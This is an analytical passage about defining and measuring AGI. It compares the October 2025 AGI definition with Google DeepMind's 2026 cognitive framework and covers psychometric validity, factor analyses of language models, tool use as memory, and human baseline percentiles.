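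The choice of rule doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under the October 2025 definition. A system with full marks in all ten domains gets 100% under every rule in the table, and a system that misses even one point gets less. The choice does affect how close to AGI a system appears to be. Khoja and Hiscott's article describes AI as "already halfway to AGI", a claim that depends on equal weights and an ordinary average. The claim also doesn't mean that half of the work is done, since the remaining points could be much harder to get than the first 57.

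### Khoja's forecast

In the same article, published in October 2025, Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast is his own and doesn't necessarily reflect the views of his co-authors on the definition paper.

Khoja and Hiscott consider how big an advance is needed in each domain where GPT-5 lost points. They distinguish ordinary research and engineering from a "standard breakthrough", such as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and from a "paradigm shift" on the scale of pretrained Transformers, the basis of modern language models. They expect ordinary research and engineering to be enough for every domain except memory storage.

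Khoja and Hiscott base their case for vision mainly on how fast scores have risen. Besides the improvement on SPACE, they cite MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a room. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, though the pass mark is 90%. Their case is weaker for intuitive physics. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and the pass mark is 85%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that models may need more fundamental advances to understand the physical world. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, which is plausible but isn't evidence about intuitive physics in particular.

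They think better vision would also fix most of what was missing in reasoning. When an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse, although a person would hardly notice the difference. This suggests the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than working out the rules.

Because a startup called Sesame AI had already built much better voice models, Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the big companies haven't made hearing a priority. Anthropic's Claude models made up facts far less often than OpenAI's did, so another company had already reduced at least part of GPT-5's problem. Models were also getting faster and cheaper every year, and they already had good working memory for text, which Khoja and Hiscott expect to extend to pictures and sound.

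Memory storage is the exception, because they think it needs a breakthrough, perhaps a way for a model to keep adjusting its own parameters as it gains experience. They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, because the leading companies were working on the problem and some proposed solutions were close to existing methods. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a model could update its parameters during a conversation.

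The forecast can't come true without that breakthrough, because even a system with full marks everywhere else would need at least five of the ten storage points to reach 95%. By contrast, a system could make up facts as often as GPT-5 did, lose all four points for it, and still reach 96%.

Khoja later reshared the article he wrote with Hiscott, adding that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast. He kept the same dates and probabilities and didn't give AGI scores for the new models.

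## Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) defends its approach by noting that psychologists have spent decades designing tests to isolate separate mental abilities. But those tests are made for people and rely on things nearly all people have in common, such as how they learn words and how quickly they forget. A language model may share none of these, so a test that isolates an ability in people could measure something else in a machine. This is the main scientific objection to the paper's definition, and it applies to any other definition that uses human tests. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list it among the main sources of uncertainty in their own framework.

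### What a score is supposed to mean

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If polite models got high scores whether or not they flattered anyone, the test would be measuring politeness.

Digit span is an old test of short-term memory. A psychologist reads out a series of digits, and the test-taker repeats them in order. Most adults manage about seven. The test is informative because people have to hold the first digits in mind while the later ones arrive, and the same limited capacity makes it hard for them to do long sums in their heads or follow a complicated sentence.

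A language model receives the digits as text in its context window, which is the text it can use at one time. Some context windows can hold a whole book, so a model with one can repeat 500 digits by copying them, much as a person could read them off a sheet of paper. We would expect a person who could remember 500 digits to easily keep track of who promised what in a long negotiation. We can't infer this about the model from its perfect score, which shows only that it copies accurately.

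The AGI definition has a milder version of this problem. Its text-based tests of working memory use short lists of words and numbers, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on them, even though GPT-5 is much better at handling long documents. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge this and point out that the improvement appears in GPT-5's reading score instead.

A test has measurement invariance across two populations if the same score means the same thing in both. More exactly, test-takers with equal ability should get the same score on average, whichever population they belong to.

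People learn most words from reading and conversation by working out the meanings from context, so someone who scores well on a vocabulary test has usually read a lot and understood it. But a language model may have trained on several dictionaries and on thousands of pages that quote them. The test still measures the model's vocabulary correctly, but we can't conclude from the score how well the model understands what it reads.

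Suppose that comprehension runs from 0 to 15, and that these formulas give the average vocabulary score at each level:

- people: 20 + 4 × comprehension
- models: 55 + 1 × comprehension

A person who scores 60 then has comprehension of about 10, but a model with the same score has only about 5. Researchers test for invariance by checking whether the two numbers in the formula are the same for both populations. To do that, they need other evidence of comprehension that they already trust for both people and machines, and such evidence is hard to find.

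The clearest failures so far come from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. These often include opposite statements about the same trait, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 psychological scales and compared them with large samples of people. People's scores on the two kinds of statement correlated negatively, as they should, at −0.69 to −0.82. The models' scores correlated positively, at +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. Such biases explained 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

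A model can answer a human test consistently even if the test doesn't measure the same thing in models as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts earlier work in which three models took a standard personality test. Their answers looked consistent by the usual measure, but they didn't form the five personality factors that the test finds in people. Scores on human tests also don't reliably predict what a model will do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The results did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and in some cases the correlation was negative.

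Tests of ability are safer than questionnaires because a tendency to agree with statements doesn't help a model solve an equation. But the models' results on Raven's puzzles suggest that a reasoning test that uses pictures may partly measure how well a model perceives images.

### Do machines have the human factors?

If the tests behind CHC theory measure the same abilities in machines as in people, a factor analysis of many models' scores should group the tests similarly.

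Ilić and Gignac (2024) checked this directly in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They picked 12 tests and assigned three to each of four CHC abilities: reasoning about new problems, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

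Among the machines tested, every test correlated positively with every other. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A single general factor explained about 66% of the variation in the machines' scores, while in people it typically explains 40–50%.

But Ilić and Gignac didn't find the four abilities as separate factors. Their four-factor model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They got a good fit only with the general factor plus one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge.

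The HellaSwag test asks which of four sentences most plausibly continues a description of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac counted it as a reasoning test, but it correlated at 0.95 with one of the reading tests and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, which were about math. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had labeled it domain knowledge, but in their data it grouped with tests of reading comprehension. Experts can disagree about which human ability a test requires, and models' scores may not support either opinion.

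This evidence against the human factors is weaker than it seems. Ilić and Gignac concede that their reasoning tests were "acceptable rather than good or excellent". Reading and knowledge are also hard to separate in people. They cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91.

The 2023 study found three factors, which the researchers named reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Language modeling is the ability to predict the next piece of a text, and CHC theory includes nothing like it. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling. However, the study covered only 29 models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.95 counts as a good fit. Ryan Burnell, the study's first author, later led the writing of Google DeepMind's framework.

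Newer studies have used more models or looked at change over time. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to work out which abilities influence which. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of popular benchmarks. Krakauer (2026) tracked the general factor from year to year in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

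| Study | Models | Tests | What the scores formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors, which together explain 82% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor (66%) and a smaller one for reading and knowledge |
| Jin and colleagues | More than 1,500 | 6 | Three abilities in a chain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor (75%) |
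| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor (90%, or 77% after correcting for release date) |

None of these studies recovered the human factors. Most found a single general factor that was stronger than the one in people, but several mundane reasons could explain its strength.

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which by itself makes scores on different benchmarks correlate. Krakauer corrected for this by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose, then analyzing how far each model was above or below the expected score for its release date. The general factor still explained 77% of the variation, so progress over time explains only part of the correlation.

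Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors researchers find across language models often just reflect the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When he used a statistical model that treats size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. His statistical model also predicted scores on new tests more accurately than methods based on size and past scores that ignored measurement error. But in the larger sample, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor, so size accounted for only about 29% of the variation in that factor. The amount and quality of training data probably matter as well.

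Many models are also modified versions of the same few base models, so they resemble each other. Jin and colleagues found that they had to control for the base model to see how abilities were related. After doing so, they concluded that general problem-solving contributes to following instructions, which contributes to mathematical reasoning. They inferred this from existing scores and didn't train any models to test it, so the conclusion depends on their statistical assumptions.

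Krakauer believes that the general factor is now weakening because companies have begun to specialize. It explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months. Each group had only seven models, and his significance tests didn't confirm a second factor.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill for another, because most of the correlations between benchmarks turned negative once he removed the general factor. Much of this effect is arithmetic. If you subtract what a model's five scores have in common, the remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

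### From many models to one

Even a perfect factor analysis would describe how models differ from each other, not how any one of them works. Houses with more bedrooms tend to have more bathrooms and bigger kitchens, so a survey of houses would find a strong general factor that we could call size. But adding a bedroom to a house doesn't add a bathroom. Similarly, a company could train a model on more chemistry without making it any better at poetry, even if the two abilities correlated strongly across all existing models.

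Carroll and Horn's disagreement about *g* was also about whether a pattern in scores across people reflects something real inside each person. The two are easier to tell apart in machines. If only one language model existed, it could do the same things, but there would be no correlations between test scores to calculate, and so no general factor.

Correlations across models are still useful for predicting a model's abilities. If a new model is good at programming, it is probably good at science questions too. This prediction is less reliable if the model's developers built it in an unusual way or trained it on the programming test.

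Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. None of the studies in the table tested whether models could remember something for several days. If they had, every model without long-term storage would have scored zero. Scores that are all zero don't correlate with anything, so the general factor would have looked just as strong. A high general score therefore doesn't show that a model has long-term memory, which is a good reason to keep a long checklist that includes abilities ordinary AI benchmarks leave out.

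A strong general factor is therefore not evidence of AGI in the usual sense. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed using the term for the positive correlations themselves, so that a weak system could have AGI as well as a strong one. That matches how psychologists talk about general intelligence, which people have at every level of ability. But under that definition AGI would already have existed in 2024, and a government or an employer couldn't tell from the term what a system can do. Even Ilić and Gignac avoided the term for their own result and called it "artificial general ability", partly because their tests included nothing spatial and partly because the models might have acquired expertise rather than intelligence.

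The October 2025 definition can work as a checklist even if its ten domains aren't separate parts of a machine's mind. If people can do something and a machine can't, the machine doesn't match people, whatever the reason. Using a domain score to explain a failure or predict a success is harder to justify. For example, a full score in working memory isn't enough to predict that a model will handle every task for which people use working memory.

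### Rating the questions instead of the test-takers

In 2025, José Hernández-Orallo, who had worked with Burnell on the 2023 study, joined Lexin Zhou and other colleagues in rating what each question requires, rather than looking for patterns in the scores. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales for things such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 and beyond. A language model assigns the ratings by following written descriptions of each level.

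For example, a question about the causes of a famous war might get a 3 for knowledge of social science and a 1 for logical reasoning. A puzzle about seating quarrelsome guests at a table might get a 0 for knowledge and a 4 for reasoning. To measure a model's reasoning, the researchers look at how its success rate falls as questions demand more reasoning. Suppose it answers 95% of questions correctly at level 2, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5. Its reasoning ability is then 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

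This score depends only on the ratings and one model's answers, so it doesn't change when other models improve. The ratings can also show that a test doesn't measure what its name suggests, for example if a "reasoning" test requires expert knowledge of chemistry. Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 models and 63 tasks and used them to predict which individual questions a model would get right, including questions from unfamiliar tasks. Successful predictions of this kind are better evidence of construct validity than a tidy set of factors.

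The original objection still partly applies to ADeLe, because people wrote its scales and drew on human psychology. A question that is very easy for a person can be hard for a machine. Language models, for example, read text in chunks that often contain several letters, and for years many miscounted the letters in short words. A scale based on what people find hard would rate counting those letters as very easy. ADeLe also doesn't specify which levels would count as AGI. To set those levels, someone would have to place people on the same scales.

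### Do tools and notes count?

This section has so far considered models on their own, but people usually use them with other software. A model that forgets everything between sessions can look up earlier conversations in a database, and one that is unsure of a fact can search the internet. Hendrycks and his co-authors call both "capability contortions", and their memory tests don't allow either.

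They think search hides two separate problems. A model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory that grows with experience, which they consider more serious. Looking up a document isn't the same as having learned from last week's work. As an example of real memory, they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This could be a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a finished model.

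An adapter and a folder of notes are both files that a computer saves to disk and loads later, so it is hard to explain why only the adapter should count as memory. The adapter changes how the model responds, whereas the model has to read the notes each time, which takes up space in its context window. This is a real difference in how the memory works, but a definition of AGI is supposed to be about what a system can do.

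The definition also allows a practice that fits its own description of a contortion. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This uses their skill at producing text to make up for their weakness at solving hard problems in one go. GPT-5 could reason this way during its test, and it lost no points on its reasoning score for doing so. Chain of thought also takes extra computation, which was one of the objections Hendrycks and his co-authors raised to long contexts. They could reply that a chain of thought comes from the model itself, while a search engine is an outside source. That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't account for notes that a model writes itself.

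Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer, for practical reasons, to test the whole system. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate, so an outside tester might not be able to isolate the model. Even if they could, the result wouldn't tell users how the product performs. Burnell and colleagues also point out that the human brain has specialized parts that work together. When they test memory, they want to know how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of whether it uses anything resembling human short-term or long-term memory.

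Krakauer makes a similar case more bluntly, comparing testing these models without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. But psychologists do forbid writing during a digit span test, since anyone with a pencil could get a perfect score. Burnell and colleagues accept this point, writing that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They would decide which tools to allow on each test, for both people and machines.

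The best argument for allowing tools is Hendrycks and his co-authors' own claim that long contexts fail when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. If they are right, a long enough test will expose the failure even if tools are allowed. If a system with notes passes even that test, it is odd to insist that it can't remember. A ban makes more sense when the test is short and simple, because the system can then pass by relying on its notes alone.

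### One note-taking model under three rules

Suppose a model writes notes in files at the end of each session and reads them at the start of the next. A tester shows it 20 words and two days later asks it to list them. It lists all 20 with its files and none without them. Suppose also that a typical person lists six unaided and all 20 with a notebook.

| Rule | Model's result | Compared with | Verdict |
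|---|---|---|---|
| No external tools (October 2025 definition) | 0 | A pass mark of 18 | Fails |
| Files for the model, nothing for people | 20 | 6 | Far ahead of people |
| Files for the model, notebooks for people (DeepMind framework) | 20 | 20 | Equal to people |

If the model fails the other memory storage tests in the same way but gets full marks in the other nine domains, its AGI score is 90%. If the tester allows the files and the model loses only two of the ten storage points, because its notes can't capture pictures, its score rises to 98%. Both scores are too low for AGI, but the same model appears to have amnesia under one rule about files and only a minor gap under the other.

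The second rule is unfair to people. The third is fair, but it turns a memory test into a copying test, which almost everyone passes. It also applies only if the files come with the system. If a user added the note-taking software, the same model could pass in one product and fail in another, much as the ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the harness.

A better test would make it hard to know what to write down. For example, a customer might mention in passing on Monday that she hates long emails. On Friday, the tester asks the model to write to her, without mentioning the complaint. To keep the email short, the model must recognize on Monday that the remark is worth writing down, then find it on Friday among hundreds of other notes. A person with a notebook would face much the same problem, although they might remember the remark without it. The tester could then tell good notes from bad ones without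 deciding whether a file is part of the model.

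## Google DeepMind's 2026 plan to measure people and machines on the same tasks

Burnell and colleagues centered the framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on comparing machines with people. They plan to give both the same tasks and see where each machine falls within the human range. Testers need such a comparison for every ability. If they let a machine use notes, for example, they need to know how well people do with a notebook. Burnell and colleagues also think that earlier efforts, including the October 2025 definition, miss parts of human cognition.

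The tasks would cover ten faculties. Eight of them are basic:

- perception: taking in images, sound and text
- generation: producing text, speech and actions
- attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions
- learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory: storing and retrieving information over time
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition: knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking, for example how likely an answer is to be right
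- executive functions: planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that need several basic faculties at once. To haggle over a price, for instance, you have to notice the seller's tone of voice, remember the last offer and stop yourself from accepting too soon. Burnell and colleagues included composites because tests of separate faculties don't show how well a system can combine them.

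An appendix divides the faculties into dozens of narrower abilities, some of them unexpected. Memory includes forgetting outdated information, and social cognition includes deception and persuasion, which Burnell and colleagues admit could be harmful. Training a model never to mislead anyone might therefore lower its score, unless the testers could tell whether it was unwilling or unable to deceive. Burnell and colleagues want to study what a system tends to do separately from what it can do, but that is hard in a test of deception.

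### Two lists of ten

The October 2025 definition also has ten headings, but they are not the same ten.

| Domain in the October 2025 definition | Closest match in the DeepMind framework |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception and generation |
| Mathematical ability | Reasoning and problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Mostly reasoning and problem solving |
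| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Mostly perception |
| Auditory processing | Perception and generation |
| Speed | None |

Attention, metacognition and social cognition are faculties in DeepMind's framework but not domains in the definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors test pieces of them under other headings. The question about the moldy chips, which depends on what a shopper could know, is part of reasoning, and the limit on made-up facts partly tests whether a system can detect gaps in its knowledge. Each of these pieces is worth at most four points out of 100, so a system with very poor social skills would lose only a few points under the definition but have an obvious gap in its DeepMind profile.

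Burnell and colleagues would record speed on the tasks for every faculty instead of giving it a separate heading. They agree that speed is partly a mental ability, since a good strategy saves time, but it also depends on the hardware and the network. Seven of the 43 points GPT-5 lost were for speed, and none of the ten headings in a DeepMind profile would show that weakness directly.

Image generation earns points under the October 2025 definition, but Burnell and colleagues mention it alongside lidar, which measures distances with laser light, as something AI systems can do and people can't. They also count controlling a body or a robot as part of generation, while the definition leaves out physical skill.

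Both groups relied on the science of the human mind, but Burnell and colleagues went beyond the test scores behind CHC theory. They also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal processes that everyone shares. This helps explain why fluid reasoning, a broad ability in CHC theory, is only one of five kinds of problem solving in their framework.

Burnell and colleagues wanted a practical framework and don't claim to have found the natural divisions of the mind. They note that the boundaries between some abilities are unclear. Learning and memory may be hard to test separately, researchers often count control of attention as an executive function, and knowledge of one's own abilities could be a kind of general knowledge.

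Most of the specific abilities, such as deduction or understanding speech, appear in both lists. That is some evidence that they are real, or at least that psychologists agree about them. But the two groups chose how to sort these abilities under headings.

How abilities are grouped can change a result. The framework puts knowledge of facts and memory for events in the same faculty, memory. If testers averaged the two, a model that knew far more facts than any person could score above the human median in memory even if it remembered nothing from the day before. The same model would score zero on storage under the October 2025 definition, which makes storage a separate domain. The framework's separate test of learning might reveal the problem, but only if testers checked whether the model kept what it had learned.

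### From tasks to percentiles

Burnell and colleagues propose three stages: test the system, test people on the same tasks, and combine the results into a cognitive profile.

Google DeepMind wants each task to target a particular ability, so that a failure shows which ability is weak. The questions should be private, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, from multiple choice to open answers, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower anyone's score. Some tasks should be easy for people, since machines sometimes fail at those, and others should test the limits of human ability.

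A large sample of people would then do the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults, because many useful abilities develop fully only in adulthood. They also require participants to have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, because school improves many of these abilities. They don't specify a country, although a sample representative of Norway would probably produce different medians from one representative of the whole world.

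Next, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. If 620 out of 1,000 people do worse at attention, the system is at the 62nd percentile. This puts different tests on a common scale, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. When most people get nearly every question right, one extra mistake can lower a system by dozens of percentiles. If more than half get full marks, no system can score above the median. This is another reason to mix easy and hard tasks.

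Testers also have to combine results from several tasks into one score per faculty. They could average the results or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates both how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. Burnell and colleagues don't prescribe a method but ask for margins of error, partly because an AI system can do well at a task once and badly the next time.

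There is no equivalent of the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues don't add up the ten results, and the three profiles in their paper belong to imaginary systems:

- A system below the human median in one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
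- A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

The researchers don't call any of these AGI. They want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in every faculty, but the uncertainty in such a maximum is hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000, ten people are above the 99th percentile, but one person sets the maximum, and the best person in another sample could easily be much better or worse.

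### How many people would pass?

If a government ignored this caution and defined AGI as scoring above the human median in all ten faculties, most people would not meet the standard, even though it sounds modest.

Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only about 0.1% of the sample (one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024) would be above the median in all ten.

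People's abilities aren't independent, however. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about as strongly as mental tests usually do in people, and the scores followed bell curves, 1 in 11 people would pass, or about 9%. There is a neat way to see why:

1. Treat each of a person's ten scores as the sum of a shared part, G, which is the same in all ten, and a separate part, S, which is different for each faculty. All these parts vary equally and have an average of zero. The shared part then accounts for half the variation, which gives a correlation of 0.5.
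2. The person is above the median in a faculty if G + S is more than zero, or in other words if S is greater than −G.
3. So they are above the median in all ten if −G is smaller than all ten values of S.
4. Those are eleven independent numbers from the same bell curve, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −G is the smallest is therefore 1 in 11.

The result depends a lot on the pass mark:

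| Pass mark in every faculty | Share who pass if abilities are independent | Share who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5.6% | 31% |
| Median | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

Even with the correlations between abilities, the pass mark would have to drop to about the 14th percentile for half of people to pass. Scores that each combine several tasks might correlate more strongly than scores on single tests, which would slightly raise the share of people who pass. At a correlation of 0.7, about 17% of people would be above the median in every ability.

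A longer list of faculties is also harder to pass. At a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, 1 in 9 people would pass a list of eight, and 1 in 13 would pass a list of twelve. Splitting one faculty into two therefore makes the standard stricter, even if researchers only meant to describe the mind more accurately.

These numbers make some of the framework's descriptions look odd. At a correlation of 0.5, about 91% of the sample would be below the median in at least one faculty. The description of the weakest profile, if applied to people, would mean that nearly everyone has significant cognitive weaknesses. That is true in a sense, since most of us are bad at something, but we don't usually conclude that most people lack general intelligence.

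A system above every median matches at least half the sample in each faculty, but the people in that half differ from faculty to faculty. For example, a system exactly at the median in all ten faculties would beat about 9% of people in every faculty and lose to another 9% in every faculty. The remaining 82% would each be better than the system in some faculties and worse in others.

Some people think a definition of AGI should never exclude the average person. They argue that humans are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that almost all humans fail must be measuring something else. A demanding standard can also make AGI seem far off when machines have already reached the ordinary human range. Others reply that a definition most people meet would be useless, because the term has long meant a machine that could transform the world, and a small minority of people produce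 most of the science and invention behind such changes.

The first group is right that "above the median in everything" doesn't describe a typical human, since people are on average above the median in five of the ten faculties. But there is a good reason to ask more of a machine. People with different weaknesses work together, so a forgetful engineer can rely on a colleague with a good memory, whereas a thousand copies of one model all have the same weakness. A company could combine different models, but they may well share weaknesses too, as the zeros for long-term storage suggest.

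I think a definition can reasonably exclude most people, as long as nobody presents it as the level of an ordinary person. A possible compromise is to compare the machine with a median person who has had a month of training at each task. That wouldn't penalize people for never having learned the rules of chess, but collecting the human baseline would be extremely expensive.

### A list that its authors expect to change

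Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted criteria that wouldn't change, but Burnell and colleagues call their own taxonomy "very much a starting point" and think AI systems will certainly develop abilities that don't fit it. Later versions would need to include those abilities.

An ability that people lack, such as lidar, would not fit well in a comparison with people. Any machine that had it at all would beat everyone in the sample, and lacking it wouldn't make a machine less like a human. Such abilities could help describe AI systems, but it wouldn't be reasonable to require them for matching people.

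Other revisions could change whether a system passes. Burnell and colleagues left touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the detailed list for now because it isn't clear how important they are for intelligent behavior. Adding one later could disqualify a system that had passed, just as adding emotional intelligence could under the October 2025 definition. Burnell and colleagues also say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical work, and the results could justify dropping or merging some faculties.

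The human scores can change even if the list of abilities doesn't. Testers who need new private tasks have to collect new human baselines, and the next sample of people may score higher or lower than the last. A model could therefore fall from the 52nd percentile to the 48th without changing. This is a nuisance for researchers who publish profiles with margins of error, but it would be a serious problem for a law that depended on the human median.

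The framework is therefore a poor way to define AGI permanently. Google DeepMind mostly wants to measure progress, and it can correct the list of abilities and still do that, as long as it doesn't compare scores from different versions as if the list hadn't changed.

### The contest to build the tests

The plan requires tests that didn't exist when Burnell and colleagues wrote it. They found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. On March 17, 2026, they announced a contest to fill these gaps on Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of two $10,000 awards for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000 each. Entries were due by April 16.

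*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by one of the two creators of Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. In one Turn Bench game, the player can gather resources every turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon an earlier plan. Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

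In another game, the player sends creatures into battle and has to learn which ones beat which. Qwen3-30B found the best matchup on its third turn but spent about ten more turns retesting the bad ones. By then the rules had reversed, and it failed to adapt. Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial.

These look like failures of planning and flexibility, but five testers are far too few to calculate a percentile. The winner also doubts that the scores predict a model's performance in real work or would stay the same if someone reworded the prompts.

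The same account describes a test of metacognition in which the tester offers a model a bet instead of asking how confident it is. For example, the model might gain $1 for a right answer, lose $3 for a wrong one and be allowed to decline. Answering makes money on average only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If the model tries to make as much money as possible, its choices show whether it can act on an estimate of its own accuracy.

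*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, which tested planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for how close its schedule came to the best possible one, which a conventional program can calculate. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with 100 on the small problems and 53.8 on the large ones.

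A person with the same instructions and no special software might score much lower than 53.8, even though that score looks mediocre next to a perfect schedule. Only testing people on the same task could show whether the model is at the 20th percentile or the 99th. Burnell and colleagues wanted this comparison for every task.

The grand prize winners are harder to establish. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* names one as GAUGE, by Eros GenAI, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had obviously written another winning entry. The article is weak evidence because it is an opinion piece that uses the story to recommend particular software. AI could also write a good test, but Burnell and colleagues asked for independent checks on every task, and winning a prize does not replace those checks.

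Google DeepMind has since released another test on Kaggle. Oran Kelly, who also co-wrote the framework, announced it on November 24 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). The test has 544 simple prompts in groups of four related questions, and 432 of the prompts are private. One prompt is to name the colors of certain letters in a neon sign.

To get credit, a model has to solve all four variants in a group correctly across repeated attempts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.6% on this stricter measure. Much of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four of a set of unrelated questions right about 89% of the time. Most of the errors came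 from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects.

People also make mistakes on easy questions when they answer hundreds of them. Rojas gives no human scores, so these results don't show whether the best models are less consistent than the median adult.

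## The argument over human breadth as the standard

The October 2025 definition and Google DeepMind's framework both compare machines with people across the whole range of human thought. Some researchers think this comparison is a mistake, however well the list of abilities is chosen. A few want the field to stop using the term AGI.

### Why start from people

Hendrycks and his co-authors base their definition on humans because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". We know one mind can learn to cook, do algebra and comfort a friend because we have met people who do all three. Nobody has met a mind that is general in some other way, so defining one would be mostly guesswork.

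A standard based on human abilities also doesn't depend on what the latest AI models happen to be good at. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that they admitted the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, but never explained why these abilities mattered less than translating or writing code, which the models did well. Anyone working from a list taken from human psychology has to count arithmetic whether or not machines can do it. The standard can still favor what machines do well, because people choose which parts of the list to keep. The October 2025 definition, for example, leaves out physical skills, which machines lacked.

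A human standard can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. Developers mostly test for things people find difficult, such as competition math. They rarely check whether a system remembers yesterday's conversation, because anyone taking an exam could do that. Hendrycks and his co-authors found that 2025 models could solve only about half of the tasks they tested, many of which look simple to a human.

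Finally, the standard is easy to understand. Most people have a rough idea of what a well-educated adult can do, while very few could say what a score on Legg and Hutter's formula means. This familiarity can mislead, since most readers will picture somebody they know, and few such people would score 100%.

### Minds unlike ours

A very capable machine could fail a test of general intelligence based on human abilities, just as an airplane would fail a test of flight that included flapping and landing on a twig.

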